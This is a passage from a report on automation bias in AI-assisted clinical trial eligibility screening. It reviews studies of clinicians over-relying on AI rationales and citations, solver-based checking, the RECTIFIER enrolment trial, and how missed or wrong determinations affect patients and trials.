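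Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used written cases in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, so their simulation is closer to eligibility screening than the image studies are. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version.

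Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases with a suitable estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. For cancers, the figures were 92% and 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases overall. Their median confidence in the misleading estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the junior residents.

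When the AI's estimate was misleading but residents had rated the findings correctly, they still followed the AI to the wrong next step in 19.4% of cases. A comparable error in screening would be to read a value of 82% correctly but wrongly mark the criterion as met because the software had.

Each group had only ten residents, so the estimate of how much training protects against automation bias is imprecise. Senior residents were also better at the task. Even when the AI's estimate was suitable, juniors put only 44% of the cancers in the right category, so some of their errors reflect lack of knowledge and would have occurred without AI. The finding is still useful because someone who cannot judge a case has little basis for contradicting the software.

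The studies suggest that experience protects best against wrong suggestions that people can judge directly. It offered less protection in the eye-tracking experiment, where experienced readers missed cancers that the AI had not flagged. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues caution that experience can also lead people to dismiss correct output.

For coordinators, the experience that matters is probably knowledge of the disease, the protocol and the local records. Someone with ten years in cancer trials may be a beginner at judging a COPD flare-up. This is extrapolated from physicians, because the cancer prescreening trial had too few coordinators to compare them by experience.

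### Time pressure and workload

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested whether time pressure makes reviewers accept more wrong output. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants first worked unaided, then judged the same images with a working AI system after a two-week break. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

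In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (about 7%), a participant who was initially right switched to agree with incorrect AI advice. In another 29, a participant who was initially wrong switched to agree with correct advice. Switches to incorrect advice were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 assessments each. In those cases, the final estimates were less accurate with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth compared with 19.4 without it.

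The 7% is a share of all assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often participants followed wrong advice. But people who estimate the same image twice seldom give the same number, so some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened without AI. No group repeated the task unaided to show how many. The difference in error size is also uncertain because it is based on 19 widely scattered results in each condition.

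Rosbach and colleagues have firmer evidence on how far participants moved towards the AI. They scored each assessment like this:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Reliance is measured as the share of the gap between a person's first estimate and the AI's that the person then closes. Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 35% has moved 15 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 0.75. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Relying on the AI under time pressure was reasonable on the whole, since the average error was 12.2 points with it and 15.3 without.

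More experienced participants again relied less on the AI. The reliance score fell by 0.06 for each step up through four experience bands, from under five years in the field to over 15. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in an assisted answer is not evidence that they checked it independently.

Evidence conflicts on whether a heavier workload increases automation bias. Lyell and Coiera's review links the bias to cognitive load, the mental effort a decision demands. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an experiment that Lyell also led, participants missed prescribing mistakes that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts. But neither more complex tasks nor interruptions increased these errors, contrary to what the researchers expected.

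A coordinator's time pressure usually comes from a queue of patients, not a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues say the same of pathologists and acknowledge that people may react differently to a heavy caseload. A queue might affect screening mainly by leaving too little time for the long searches that verification needs. A ten-second judgement of one image cannot reproduce those searches. On yes/no criteria, a larger error could mean passing a patient far outside the limit instead of just outside it. Nobody has shown either effect in trial staff.

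### When the coordinator and the AI already agree

By the time Ruth's file reaches the investigator, the AI has returned its determinations and the coordinator has confirmed them. The investigator sees what look like two independent opinions in agreement, but the coordinator may have just followed the software.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 determinations on a yes/no criterion and gets 90% of them right. A coordinator with the same habits as the earlier hypothetical reviewer, who is 80% accurate alone, overrides 3% of the right determinations and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. The two then agree on 873 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so 7.4% of the agreed answers are wrong. If the coordinator had judged each case independently, they would have agreed on 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and 2.7% of the agreed answers would have been wrong.

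An investigator who assumes independence therefore underestimates the risk by almost two-thirds. The coordinator's confirmation has reduced the chance of error only from 10% to 7.4%, a modest improvement for an extra reviewer. The investigator would also overestimate how long it takes to find each error. At two minutes a check, they would expect it to take 74 minutes, when the true figure is 27.

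Labelling the determinations that came from software would correct the false impression of two opinions, but it might not make the investigator any more critical. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. An investigator could therefore defer to a trusted coordinator much as the coordinator deferred to the software.

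The coordinator may also check less carefully because an investigator will review the file later, and the investigator may do the same because a coordinator has already checked it. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors and each reviewer corrects 30% of the errors that reach them. The coordinator corrects 30 and the investigator corrects 21 of the remaining 70, which leaves 49 errors in files that both have approved. More may remain in practice, since the errors the coordinator misses are likely to be the harder ones to find.

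This account of the sign-off chain is inferred from experiments on individuals. None of the studies described here tested an investigator reviewing the work of a coordinator who had used an AI. The investigator's review can also only catch patients who were wrongly included, because the investigator never sees the files of suitable patients who were screened out.

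## How AI explanations and citations affect trust

Screening software shows a rationale and a citation with each determination so that a coordinator can check it without searching the whole record. This works well when the cited passage settles the criterion, and checking a cited FEV1 of 62%, for example, takes seconds. But a passage can seem to settle a criterion when it doesn't, which gives the coordinator a reason to stop looking. The evidence on explanations in eligibility screening consists mainly of clinicians' ratings of the rationales.

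### How often a wrong decision comes with a good rationale

Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024) collected an early set of clinician ratings of AI explanations in *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*. They had GPT-4 judge patients with diabetes against 13 inclusion criteria, using a public benchmark of clinical notes. For each criterion, they sampled the rationales for 20 right decisions and up to 20 wrong ones, 486 in total. Two clinicians rated the rationales as correct, partially correct or incorrect, based on how well they matched the patient's record.

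| GPT-4's decision | Rationale correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89% | 8% | 3% |
| Wrong | 67% | 8% | 25% |

Wornow and colleagues count the first two columns together as coherent rationales, which gives 97% for right decisions and 75% for wrong ones.

Wornow and colleagues suggest that some decisions marked wrong had correct rationales because the benchmark's answers were wrong or because clinicians could reasonably disagree about them. The two experts who wrote those answers agreed only moderately with each other. The model may also have reported the record accurately in a rationale but misapplied the criterion. To the extent that the benchmark was at fault, the 75% overstates how often a real error comes with a good rationale.

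Suppose a tool makes 1,000 determinations and gets 100 wrong. Taken at face value, the figures imply that coherent rationales would accompany 75 of the wrong determinations and 873 of the right ones, so a coherent rationale lowers the chance of error only from 10% to 7.9%. Incorrect rationales would accompany the other 25 wrong determinations and 27 right ones, so almost half of the determinations with an incorrect rationale would be wrong. A coordinator therefore has a strong reason to search the record after an incorrect rationale, but little reason to skip the search after a coherent one. Searching only after incorrect rationales would miss three quarters of the errors.

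These ratings cannot show whether newer models give better or worse rationales for their errors. The clinicians also had no task other than judging the rationales, so a coordinator with a queue of patients may notice fewer bad ones.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

Sources can help people catch errors. In the first part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered factual questions with ChatGPT. They answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and had checked its sources in seven of those cases. In another four cases, they checked the sources and still accepted a wrong answer. In a larger controlled experiment in the same paper, explanations made people rely more on ChatGPT-style answers, whether the answers were right or wrong.

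Chanda and colleagues also examined the role of citations in their dermatology study, in which 46 physicians made 736 decisions before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI assistant, CORA, cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Physicians rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer before giving their final answer to each multiple-choice question.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Overall, they adopted 64.3% of correct advice and resisted 64.6% of wrong advice, in the sense of the two reliance measures defined earlier. Both figures depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

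| | A citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues describe the physicians' reliance on CORA as discriminating but not calibrated. The physicians were discriminating in that they did not simply defer to CORA. If they had, their resistance to wrong advice would have been close to zero. But their reliance was poorly calibrated, because a citation that seemed to support CORA's answer persuaded them even when the answer was wrong and no source could truly have supported it.

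Physicians were still usually right to follow a citation that seemed supportive. The left-hand column covers 144 decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of them (84%). But the physicians gave up their own answer almost as often when CORA was wrong (15 of 23, or 65%) as when it was right (77%). Apparent support made them much more willing to change their answer but did little to help them judge when they should.

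Physicians who saw no supporting citation (right-hand column) look safer because they kept 23 of 25 right answers, but they also under-relied on the AI, turning down correct advice in 33 of 50 cases.

The resistance figures are imprecise because they are based on only 23 and 25 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. These intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than the one observed.

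It is also unclear how much of the difference the citations caused. The researchers relied on the physicians' own ratings of the citations, made after seeing CORA's answer, rather than assigning good and bad citations at random. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have rated the passage more generously, and those unsure of their own answer may have been more willing both to accept the passage and to switch. No group saw CORA's answers without citations. A second look can also change answers by itself. Of the 23 right answers that physicians abandoned, six matched CORA's.

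These physicians had read the passages, or at least rated them, before they changed their answers. Their mistakes therefore differ from those of a coordinator who never opens the source, and requiring staff to open it (a safeguard discussed later) would not have prevented the physicians' mistakes. A coordinator's citations come from the patient's record instead of a textbook, and nobody has repeated the experiment with patient records.

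### Whether the format of the explanation matters

A software company can also choose how much reasoning to show. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

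| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column gives ranges because the results differed depending on whether the explanation was wrong as well as the diagnosis. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

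Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They followed correct diagnoses slightly more often (91–94%, against 81–90%), but the AI diagnoses they saw were also slightly more accurate.

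The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of GPT-4's accuracy. When they looked only at cases where its diagnosis and explanation were either right or wrong in every format, radiologists were 90% accurate with little or no explanation, 96% with the list and 94% with the reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most, and that the advantage remained when they included all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's errors. Both analyses rest on limited data, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

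The rationales in screening software most resemble the step-by-step format, while a list of five diagnoses has no real equivalent for a yes/no criterion. The experiment gives sites some reason to prefer software that shows its reasoning to software that gives only a determination, but much less reason to expect that the reasoning will help staff catch wrong determinations.

Asking staff which format they find helpful would not be enough to decide which to use. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rated all three formats about equally helpful, but they followed wrong diagnoses at least twice as often with the list. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found no correlation between physicians' satisfaction with AI answers to complex medical questions and the objective quality of the citations.

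People may also accept advice they distrust. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, had 59 nurses and nine physicians accept or reject AI recommendations for invented patients. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale, yet they accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). The AI was wrong more often than it was right, and participants learned the correct answer after every case, so they had more reason for suspicion than most coordinators do.

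### A true quotation that does not settle the criterion

Chanda and colleagues note that a source can cover the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that shows an answer is correct. The same can happen in eligibility screening.

Suppose Ruth Adler's trial also has a washout period, a time without a certain drug so that its effects wear off before the trial begins. Patients must have taken no azithromycin, an antibiotic that some people with COPD take for months to prevent flare-ups, in the 30 days before randomisation. The site plans to randomise Ruth on 1 June, and the software returns:

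- **Rationale:** The patient stopped azithromycin on 14 April, 48 days before randomisation. This is longer than the required 30 days.
- **Citation:** "Azithromycin stopped today." (Clinic letter, 14 April)
- **Determination:** Met.

But in early May, Ruth went into hospital with a flare-up and restarted the drug. Her discharge letter gives the last dose as 12 May, only 20 days before randomisation, so the determination is wrong.

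A coordinator who compares the rationale with the citation will find nothing wrong, because the quotation is accurate, it concerns the right drug, and the number of days is correct. The error is that the date belongs to an earlier course of treatment. The check is quick, but its chance of revealing this error (*d* in the formula for the effort of finding an error) is zero. Reading more citations in this way will not reveal a later course.

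As with the steroid criterion, no single passage can rule out a later dose, so the coordinator has to search everything written after 14 April.

Clinicians who reviewed GPT-4's rationales for Wornow and colleagues saw mistakes like this one. They said the most common errors included using outdated medications and laboratory values, usually when several notes mentioned the same item.

### Separating the reading from the rule

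One technical response is to use a language model only to read the text, and to have a conventional program apply the rule. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system of this kind, called VERDICT. It works in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the trial's criteria into single conditions, such as a minimum age, and records how they combine.
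2. It looks for the value of each condition in the patient's record. If the record has none, a written policy on missing information may supply one. Otherwise the condition stays unresolved.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together, decides whether the patient is eligible.
4. A language model puts the result into words but cannot change it.

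If the model has read both numbers correctly, the solver cannot make the kind of error GPT-4o made when it placed an FEV1 of 82% within a range that ends at 80%. The solver also applies the policy on missing information the same way every time. When the researchers gave that policy to matching systems based on language models alone, those systems reached the required decision in at most 81% of cases.

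VERDICT also ties the stated reasons more closely to the decision. The researchers took patients whom a system had rejected, used another model to edit each record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and ran the system again. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, VERDICT changed its decision in 84% of cases, TrialGPT in 61% and an adapted version of Wornow and colleagues' system in 27%. VERDICT's figure is uncertain, because a clinician who checked 15 of the edits made for it judged only seven to be valid. If the decision stays the same, either the stated reasons did not drive it or the system left out another reason. Either way, a coordinator who shows that a stated reason is false has not yet shown that the patient is eligible.

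The solver does not help with the washout error. If the language model reads 14 April as the date of the last dose, the solver correctly calculates that 48 is more than 30 and returns the same wrong determination. Separating the rule from the date does make it easier for the coordinator to see what to check, which is whether the record shows any dose after 2 May. The coordinator still has to do that search, but it is much shorter than searching the whole record.

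The model can also misread the criteria. In an audit of 348 criteria, a separate AI judge rated 94.3% of VERDICT's translations fully correct. The faults included incomplete ranges, such as "aged 18 to 65" recorded only as "at least 18". If the FEV1 criterion lost its upper limit, the solver would pass a patient with an FEV1 of 82%.

On one benchmark of 363 patient-trial pairs, VERDICT's answers differed from the official ones in 59. The researchers traced ten of these differences to misread criteria and 31 to gaps in the patient record that VERDICT had filled differently from the benchmark. Most of the others arose because the official answers used a looser standard for a suitable trial. Outdated dates were not among the causes, but the test was unlikely to reveal them because the patient descriptions were synthetic and much shorter than hospital records. They were therefore unlikely to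 include conflicting documents, such as an April letter that contradicted one from May.

In one printed example, VERDICT judged a 65-year-old man eligible for a trial in pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. It could confirm only one inclusion criterion, that he was at least 18, and it listed 12 other items to check in person, including whether a scan had confirmed the clot. A coordinator who reads only the word "eligible", and not that list, would not know that the determination is provisional.

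Some criteria may not suit this approach at all. *SatIR* (2026), which describes the system VERDICT builds on, notes that nuanced clinical judgements are hard to formalise completely from free text, and the system leaves the final match to a language model. An ECOG grade inferred from a description of someone's daily life is a likely example.

A clinician who compared rationales without knowing which system had produced them usually preferred VERDICT's, even when VERDICT's decision was wrong. The clinician chose VERDICT's rationale in all eight comparisons where both systems were wrong, and in five of the eight where only the other system was right, with one tie. These are very small numbers from one person, but they again suggest that a rationale can be more useful to read without being a better sign of a correct decision.

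*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* warns that legible reasoning can increase misplaced trust. The solver's output has the authority of a formal proof, but the proof covers only the last step, not the reading of the record. A reviewer impressed by it may check the extracted evidence less carefully than they would check an ordinary written rationale. The paper therefore recommends displaying that evidence at least as prominently as the solver's result. In Ruth's case, the coordinator would see the date of the clinic letter as clearly as the word "met".

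## What uncaught errors do to enrolment

A reviewer can correct a wrong determination only if the patient's file reaches them, which depends on how the site uses its software. In an advising workflow, the AI assesses every patient and a coordinator reviews all of its determinations, including the rejections. In a filtering workflow, the coordinator sees only the patients the AI has passed. If the software wrongly rules out Ruth Adler, a coordinator may still notice in an advising workflow, but nobody opens her file in a filtering one.

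The harm from automation bias depends on whether the AI advises the coordinator or filters patients. A coordinator who trusts an advisory AI too much may accept both its wrong inclusions and its wrong exclusions. When the AI filters, the coordinator's habits affect only the wrong inclusions, because the site accepted every exclusion when it chose to filter.

### What a filter lets through and what it loses

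Suppose a site screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are eligible. The software passes 90% of the eligible patients (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of the ineligible ones (its specificity). It therefore passes 90 eligible and 45 ineligible patients and rejects the other 865, including ten who are eligible.

The table shows what happens if reviewers catch 80% or 40% of the AI errors they see, assuming they never overturn a right answer.

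| Workflow | Errors caught | Ineligible patients let through | Eligible patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 80% | 9 | 10 |
| Filter | 40% | 27 | 10 |
| Advise | 80% | 9 | 2 |
| Advise | 40% | 27 | 6 |

In the filtering workflow, more careful review cuts wrong inclusions from 27 to 9, which lowers the ineligible share of accepted patients from 23% to 9%. The number of missed eligible patients stays at ten.

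Sites still have a good reason to filter, because reviewers read 135 files instead of 1,000. At the nine minutes per patient that Callies and colleagues measured, this takes about 20 hours instead of 150. Missed patients are hard to find afterwards, because only about one in 87 rejected patients is eligible. A reviewer reading rejected files at the same speed would need about 13 hours to find each one, which is the main difficulty in auditing excluded patients.

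The wrong inclusions are a bigger problem when few patients qualify. If ten of the 1,000 are eligible, the same software passes nine of them and about 50 ineligible patients. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors let through about 30 ineligible patients, more than three for every eligible one.

The example's sensitivity of 90% is realistic, but its specificity may be too high. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, found a pooled sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 74% for AI patient screening. The 95% confidence interval for specificity ran from 33% to 94%, so performance evidently varies widely between tools and settings. At a specificity of 74%, the software in the example would pass 234 ineligible patients instead of 45.

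### How errors on single criteria add up

Software that is rarely wrong about a single criterion can still make at least one error on many patients. If a trial has 30 criteria and the AI judges each correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it judges all 30 correctly for a given patient is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

Under a strict rule that rejects anyone who fails a criterion, nearly all the harm falls on eligible patients. An eligible patient gets through only if all 30 determinations are right, so the filter rejects 45 of every 100. A patient who fails exactly one criterion gets through only if the AI is wrong about that criterion and right about the other 29. The chance of that is 0.02 × 0.98²⁹, or about 1.1%. If all 900 ineligible patients failed only one criterion, about ten would get through. The coordinator could look for those ten errors but would have no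 sign of the 45 eligible patients who were rejected.

The AI would have to be right on each criterion about 99.65% of the time to lose only 10% of eligible patients under the same rule.

Real errors cluster by patient rather than occurring independently. A patient whose letters are missing or badly scanned may get several wrong determinations, while one with a tidy record gets none. As a result, more than 55% of patients would have a fully correct set, but the losses would be concentrated among patients with poor records.

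### Enrolment in the RECTIFIER trial

The best evidence on how AI screening affects enrolment comes from Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, which tested its own tool, RECTIFIER, in a randomised trial published in JAMA in February 2025. The researchers ran the test within COPILOT-HF, a heart failure trial that was then recruiting. They used a database query to find 4,476 possible candidates and randomly assigned them to AI-assisted or manual screening. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment* gives the size of each group, and HealthDay gives the percentages.

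| | AI-assisted screening | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |

Callers did not know which method had selected each eligible patient, so they could not favour one group. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* reports that staff reviewed only the charts the AI had assessed as eligible, and describes that review as short and rapid. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models (MAPS-LLM)*, likewise describes AI screening followed by an "abbreviated final review" by staff. Neither account mentions anyone reviewing the patients the AI rejected, so the tool appears to have worked as a filter.

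Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of truly eligible patients, but staff in the manual group may have reached fewer charts, because screening ran for a set period and the main outcome was the time taken to establish eligibility. The higher share of patients found eligible with AI therefore does not show that the AI spotted patients whom staff had read about and missed. Some of the extra 174 patients could also have been ineligible but accepted after a quick review. However, 7.6% of the patients found eligible with AI went on to enrol, compared with 6.7% of those found manually. If the AI group had contained many unsuitable patients, its enrolment rate would probably have been lower, although enrolment also depends on who answers the telephone and agrees.

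The gain in enrolment is based on 54 people. HealthDay reports a ratio of 1.79 between the two groups' enrolment rates over time, and a rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range from just above 1 to about 3. Three of the researchers hold shares in a company, AIwithCare.

An earlier test of the same tool on past records gives a rough idea of how many eligible patients the filter lost. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) reports that RECTIFIER had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 93.9%. It was 97.9% to 100% accurate on each of 13 criteria, yet it missed about 8% of eligible patients. If all 458 patients in the randomised trial were truly eligible and the sensitivity was the same, the tool would have missed about 38 others. At the observed rate of enrolment, about three of them would have enrolled, compared with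 a gain of 16 participants.

Manual review in the earlier test had a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 83.6%, so staff missed slightly more eligible patients than RECTIFIER did and passed many more ineligible ones. On those figures, RECTIFIER is a good filter. According to Mass General Brigham, the researchers in that test wanted clinicians to keep double-checking patients whom staff deem eligible. That check can catch wrong inclusions, but it doesn't cover patients RECTIFIER has rejected.

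### Letting the AI settle some cases

A site can also let the software decide the cases it handles well and send the rest to people. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, built MSK-MATCH to work this way. Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues tested it on the past records of 731 patients and six breast cancer trials (*AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, 2025). The system resolved 61.9% of cases automatically and sent 38.1% to human reviewers.

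Together, the software and its reviewers had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 98.7%. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, they would miss one or two eligible patients and wrongly include about 12 others, which is far better than the invented filter. But if the software automatically ruled out an eligible patient, no reviewer would have seen the mistake, just as with a simple filter.

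The division of work protects patients only if the system's errors are among the cases it refers for human review. Software can easily recognise missing information. But nothing about the washout error in Ruth's file would have looked uncertain, so a system of this kind might well have decided the case without that review.

For the cases that people did review, the AI's written explanations cut screening time from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. The 731 patients had about 121 documents each, so reviewers cannot have read much beyond what the system showed them. The high overall accuracy suggests that what they saw was usually enough for these records.

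From February to July 2026, Fang and colleagues had clinicians at a Chicago hospital and TrialGPT 2.0 separately list suitable trials for 27 cancer patients, so that neither filtered the other's choices. A panel of specialists then chose from both lists. Trials that the software found and the clinicians missed made up 69% of the final recommendations. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose by 90.9%, which in a group of 27 must mean from 11 to 21. The clinicians were looking for trials for a patient, so the result does not carry over directly to a coordinator looking for patients for one trial. But it does show how much people can miss when they search without AI. An AI rejection was also not final, because the clinicians could still put the trial on their own list.

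### When an unsuitable patient gets through

Formal screening stops many of the unsuitable patients whom reviewers let through. A patient who consents and then turns out not to qualify is called a screen failure. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) reports that about 25% of patients who reach formal screening in cancer trials are screen failures. By then, these patients have had a physical examination, laboratory tests and scans. In the example above, the less careful reviewers would send 18 more unsuitable patients through these procedures than the careful ones would, and the site would bear the cost.

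Other errors, like Ruth's week of prednisone, go uncaught because no test reveals them, and the site randomises someone who should not be in the trial. This happened long before AI screening. *A review of reporting of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs*, published in 2009, found that 33 of the 120 trials with relevant information had at least one patient who was discovered to be ineligible after randomisation. Most trials reported that under 2% of patients were ineligible, but about 6% of trials reported more than 5%, and one reported 25%. The true figures may be higher because the review could count only discovered cases.

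The danger to a wrongly enrolled participant depends on the purpose of the criterion they failed to meet. *Applying the intention-to-treat principle in practice* describes a patient with high potassium who entered a trial of a treatment that people with high potassium should not receive. Staff stopped the treatment when they discovered the mistake. In another trial, of extremely premature babies, a staff member enrolled an ineligible infant after miscalculating its gestational age. Simpson, Sweetman and Doig (2010), in *A systematic review of techniques and interventions for improving adherence*, warn that breaches of key criteria may cause avoidable harm. They searched for proven ways to prevent such breaches and found only one study, which had been reported at conferences but not published in full.

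Enrolling an ineligible patient is also a protocol deviation, a departure from the trial's rules. Under international guidance summarised in *Impact of Protocol Amendments, Personnel Experience and Social Determinants of Health*, a deviation is important if it may significantly affect the reliability of the data or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. Breaches of eligibility are a standard example. A 2026 protocol for an acid reflux trial, *Efficacy and safety of endoscopic cardia constriction ligation with a single-use endoscope*, sets out the usual consequences. The trial's leaders review the case and may drop the participant from the per-protocol analysis, which excludes people whose treatment or enrolment broke the rules. The participant stays in the intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone in their assigned group.

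Keeping ineligible participants in the analysis can hide a real benefit. Suppose a treatment improves a symptom score by ten points in eligible patients and does nothing for the others. If everyone accepted in the example enrolled and formal screening caught no errors, the average benefit would be 9.1 points with the careful reviewers (90 eligible patients out of 99) and 7.7 with the less careful ones (90 out of 117). The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the average benefit, so to have the same chance of detecting a benefit as a trial with only eligible participants, it would need 21% more participants in the first case and 69% more in the second. In practice, formal screening reduces this dilution, but poor checking can waste the enrolment that faster screening gained.

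A regulator may also refuse to consider the data. *A descriptive research* examined why data from some participants were missing from the evidence behind drug approvals in Japan. Six of its 28 findings about individuals were breaches in participant selection. In one trial of a treatment for a nerve disease, two patients had not met the requirement that steroids had failed to help them. Their original records did not match the forms the site had submitted to the trial, and a reviewer could have found the discrepancy by comparing the two.

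### Whether anyone has counted these enrolments

There appears to be no published count of ineligible patients who entered a trial because staff relied too heavily on AI. The evaluation led by Parikh measured accuracy on past records and enrolled no patients. The RECTIFIER trial did enrol patients, but its published results compare how many joined and do not include how many later proved ineligible. Qian notes that evidence from using language models in real recruitment is scarce.

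To count such enrolments, researchers would need a comparison group screened by hand, an independent check of every enrolled participant and a record of what the AI had shown the reviewer. Finding ineligible participants in a trial that used AI would not be enough, because staff make mistakes without it too.

Researchers would also need a very large trial. If 2% of participants are normally ineligible, there would be about one ineligible person among the 54 who enrolled through the RECTIFIER trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, researchers would need about 1,100 participants in each group. The lack of a count is therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare.

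### When a suitable patient is missed

A wrong exclusion leaves no reportable deviation or failed test. Ruth would not know that anyone had considered her, and the trial would have no record of her beyond the software's log. She might have received the comparison treatment and gained nothing from the trial, but the error would still deny her the choice of whether to take part.

The trial's loss depends on how many of the missed patients would have joined. Kern reports that 55% to 80% of cancer patients agreed to take part when a site found them eligible and invited them. In the AI group of the RECTIFIER trial, only 7.6% of the patients found eligible went on to enrol. A trial that missed the ten patients in the example could therefore lose anywhere from fewer than one participant to eight.

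Those participants matter most to trials that struggle to recruit. Fang and colleagues cite figures showing that 22.7% of cancer trials that test a treatment or other intervention end early, and that recruitment problems account for 34.5% of these, so about one such trial in 13 closes early because of recruitment problems. The people already enrolled have taken on the risks of a study that may never answer its question.

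A site should judge these losses against what its staff would have missed without the AI. *Translating evidence into practice* compares manual screening with an adapted version of TrialGPT in 55 real patients, 11 of whom were eligible. The software found nine of the eligible patients and wrongly passed three ineligible ones, while manual screening found four and wrongly passed one. With so few eligible patients, the confidence interval for the software's sensitivity is wide, from 52% to 95%. Still, a site whose staff miss seven in 11 eligible patients would lose fewer by filtering with this software than by screening manually, and fewer still if someone reviewed the rejections.

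Finding more candidates does not guarantee more participants. Kern describes a randomised trial with 20,707 patients in which an accurate AI model had no effect on enrolment. Recipients rejected 23.2% of the model's notifications because the information behind them lacked clinical details needed for entry. In another study that Kern cites, notices about suitable trials went out 48 hours after a scan showed that a patient's cancer had grown, and by then 20% of the patients had started another treatment. Waiting for human review can therefore keep a patient out of a trial, as a wrong exclusion would.

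### Which patients are missed

An overall sensitivity can hide large differences between groups of patients. Suppose that 50 of the 100 eligible patients in the example have complete records and 50 have records scattered across several hospitals. If the software finds 96% of the first group and 84% of the second, the overall sensitivity, which is the only figure the site would see, is still 90%, but eight of the ten missed patients have scattered records.

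Winship Cancer Institute states that prescreening errors fall disproportionately on patients from underrepresented groups, whose records may be more fragmented or spread over several health systems. It gives no figures. Software that cannot find a lung function test, for example, has to return "unclear" or guess. According to Kern, matching systems cannot classify 20% to 25% of prescreened patients. If a site treats "unclear" as "not met", it excludes patients because of gaps in their records, and patients who have moved, changed doctors or gone without care will have more gaps.

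Eligible patients can be missed before AI screening starts. The database query in the RECTIFIER trial required a documented diagnosis of heart failure, plus a heart measurement and a visit to one of the health system's clinicians in the past 24 months. Someone with heart failure who rarely saw a doctor would not have entered either arm of the trial.

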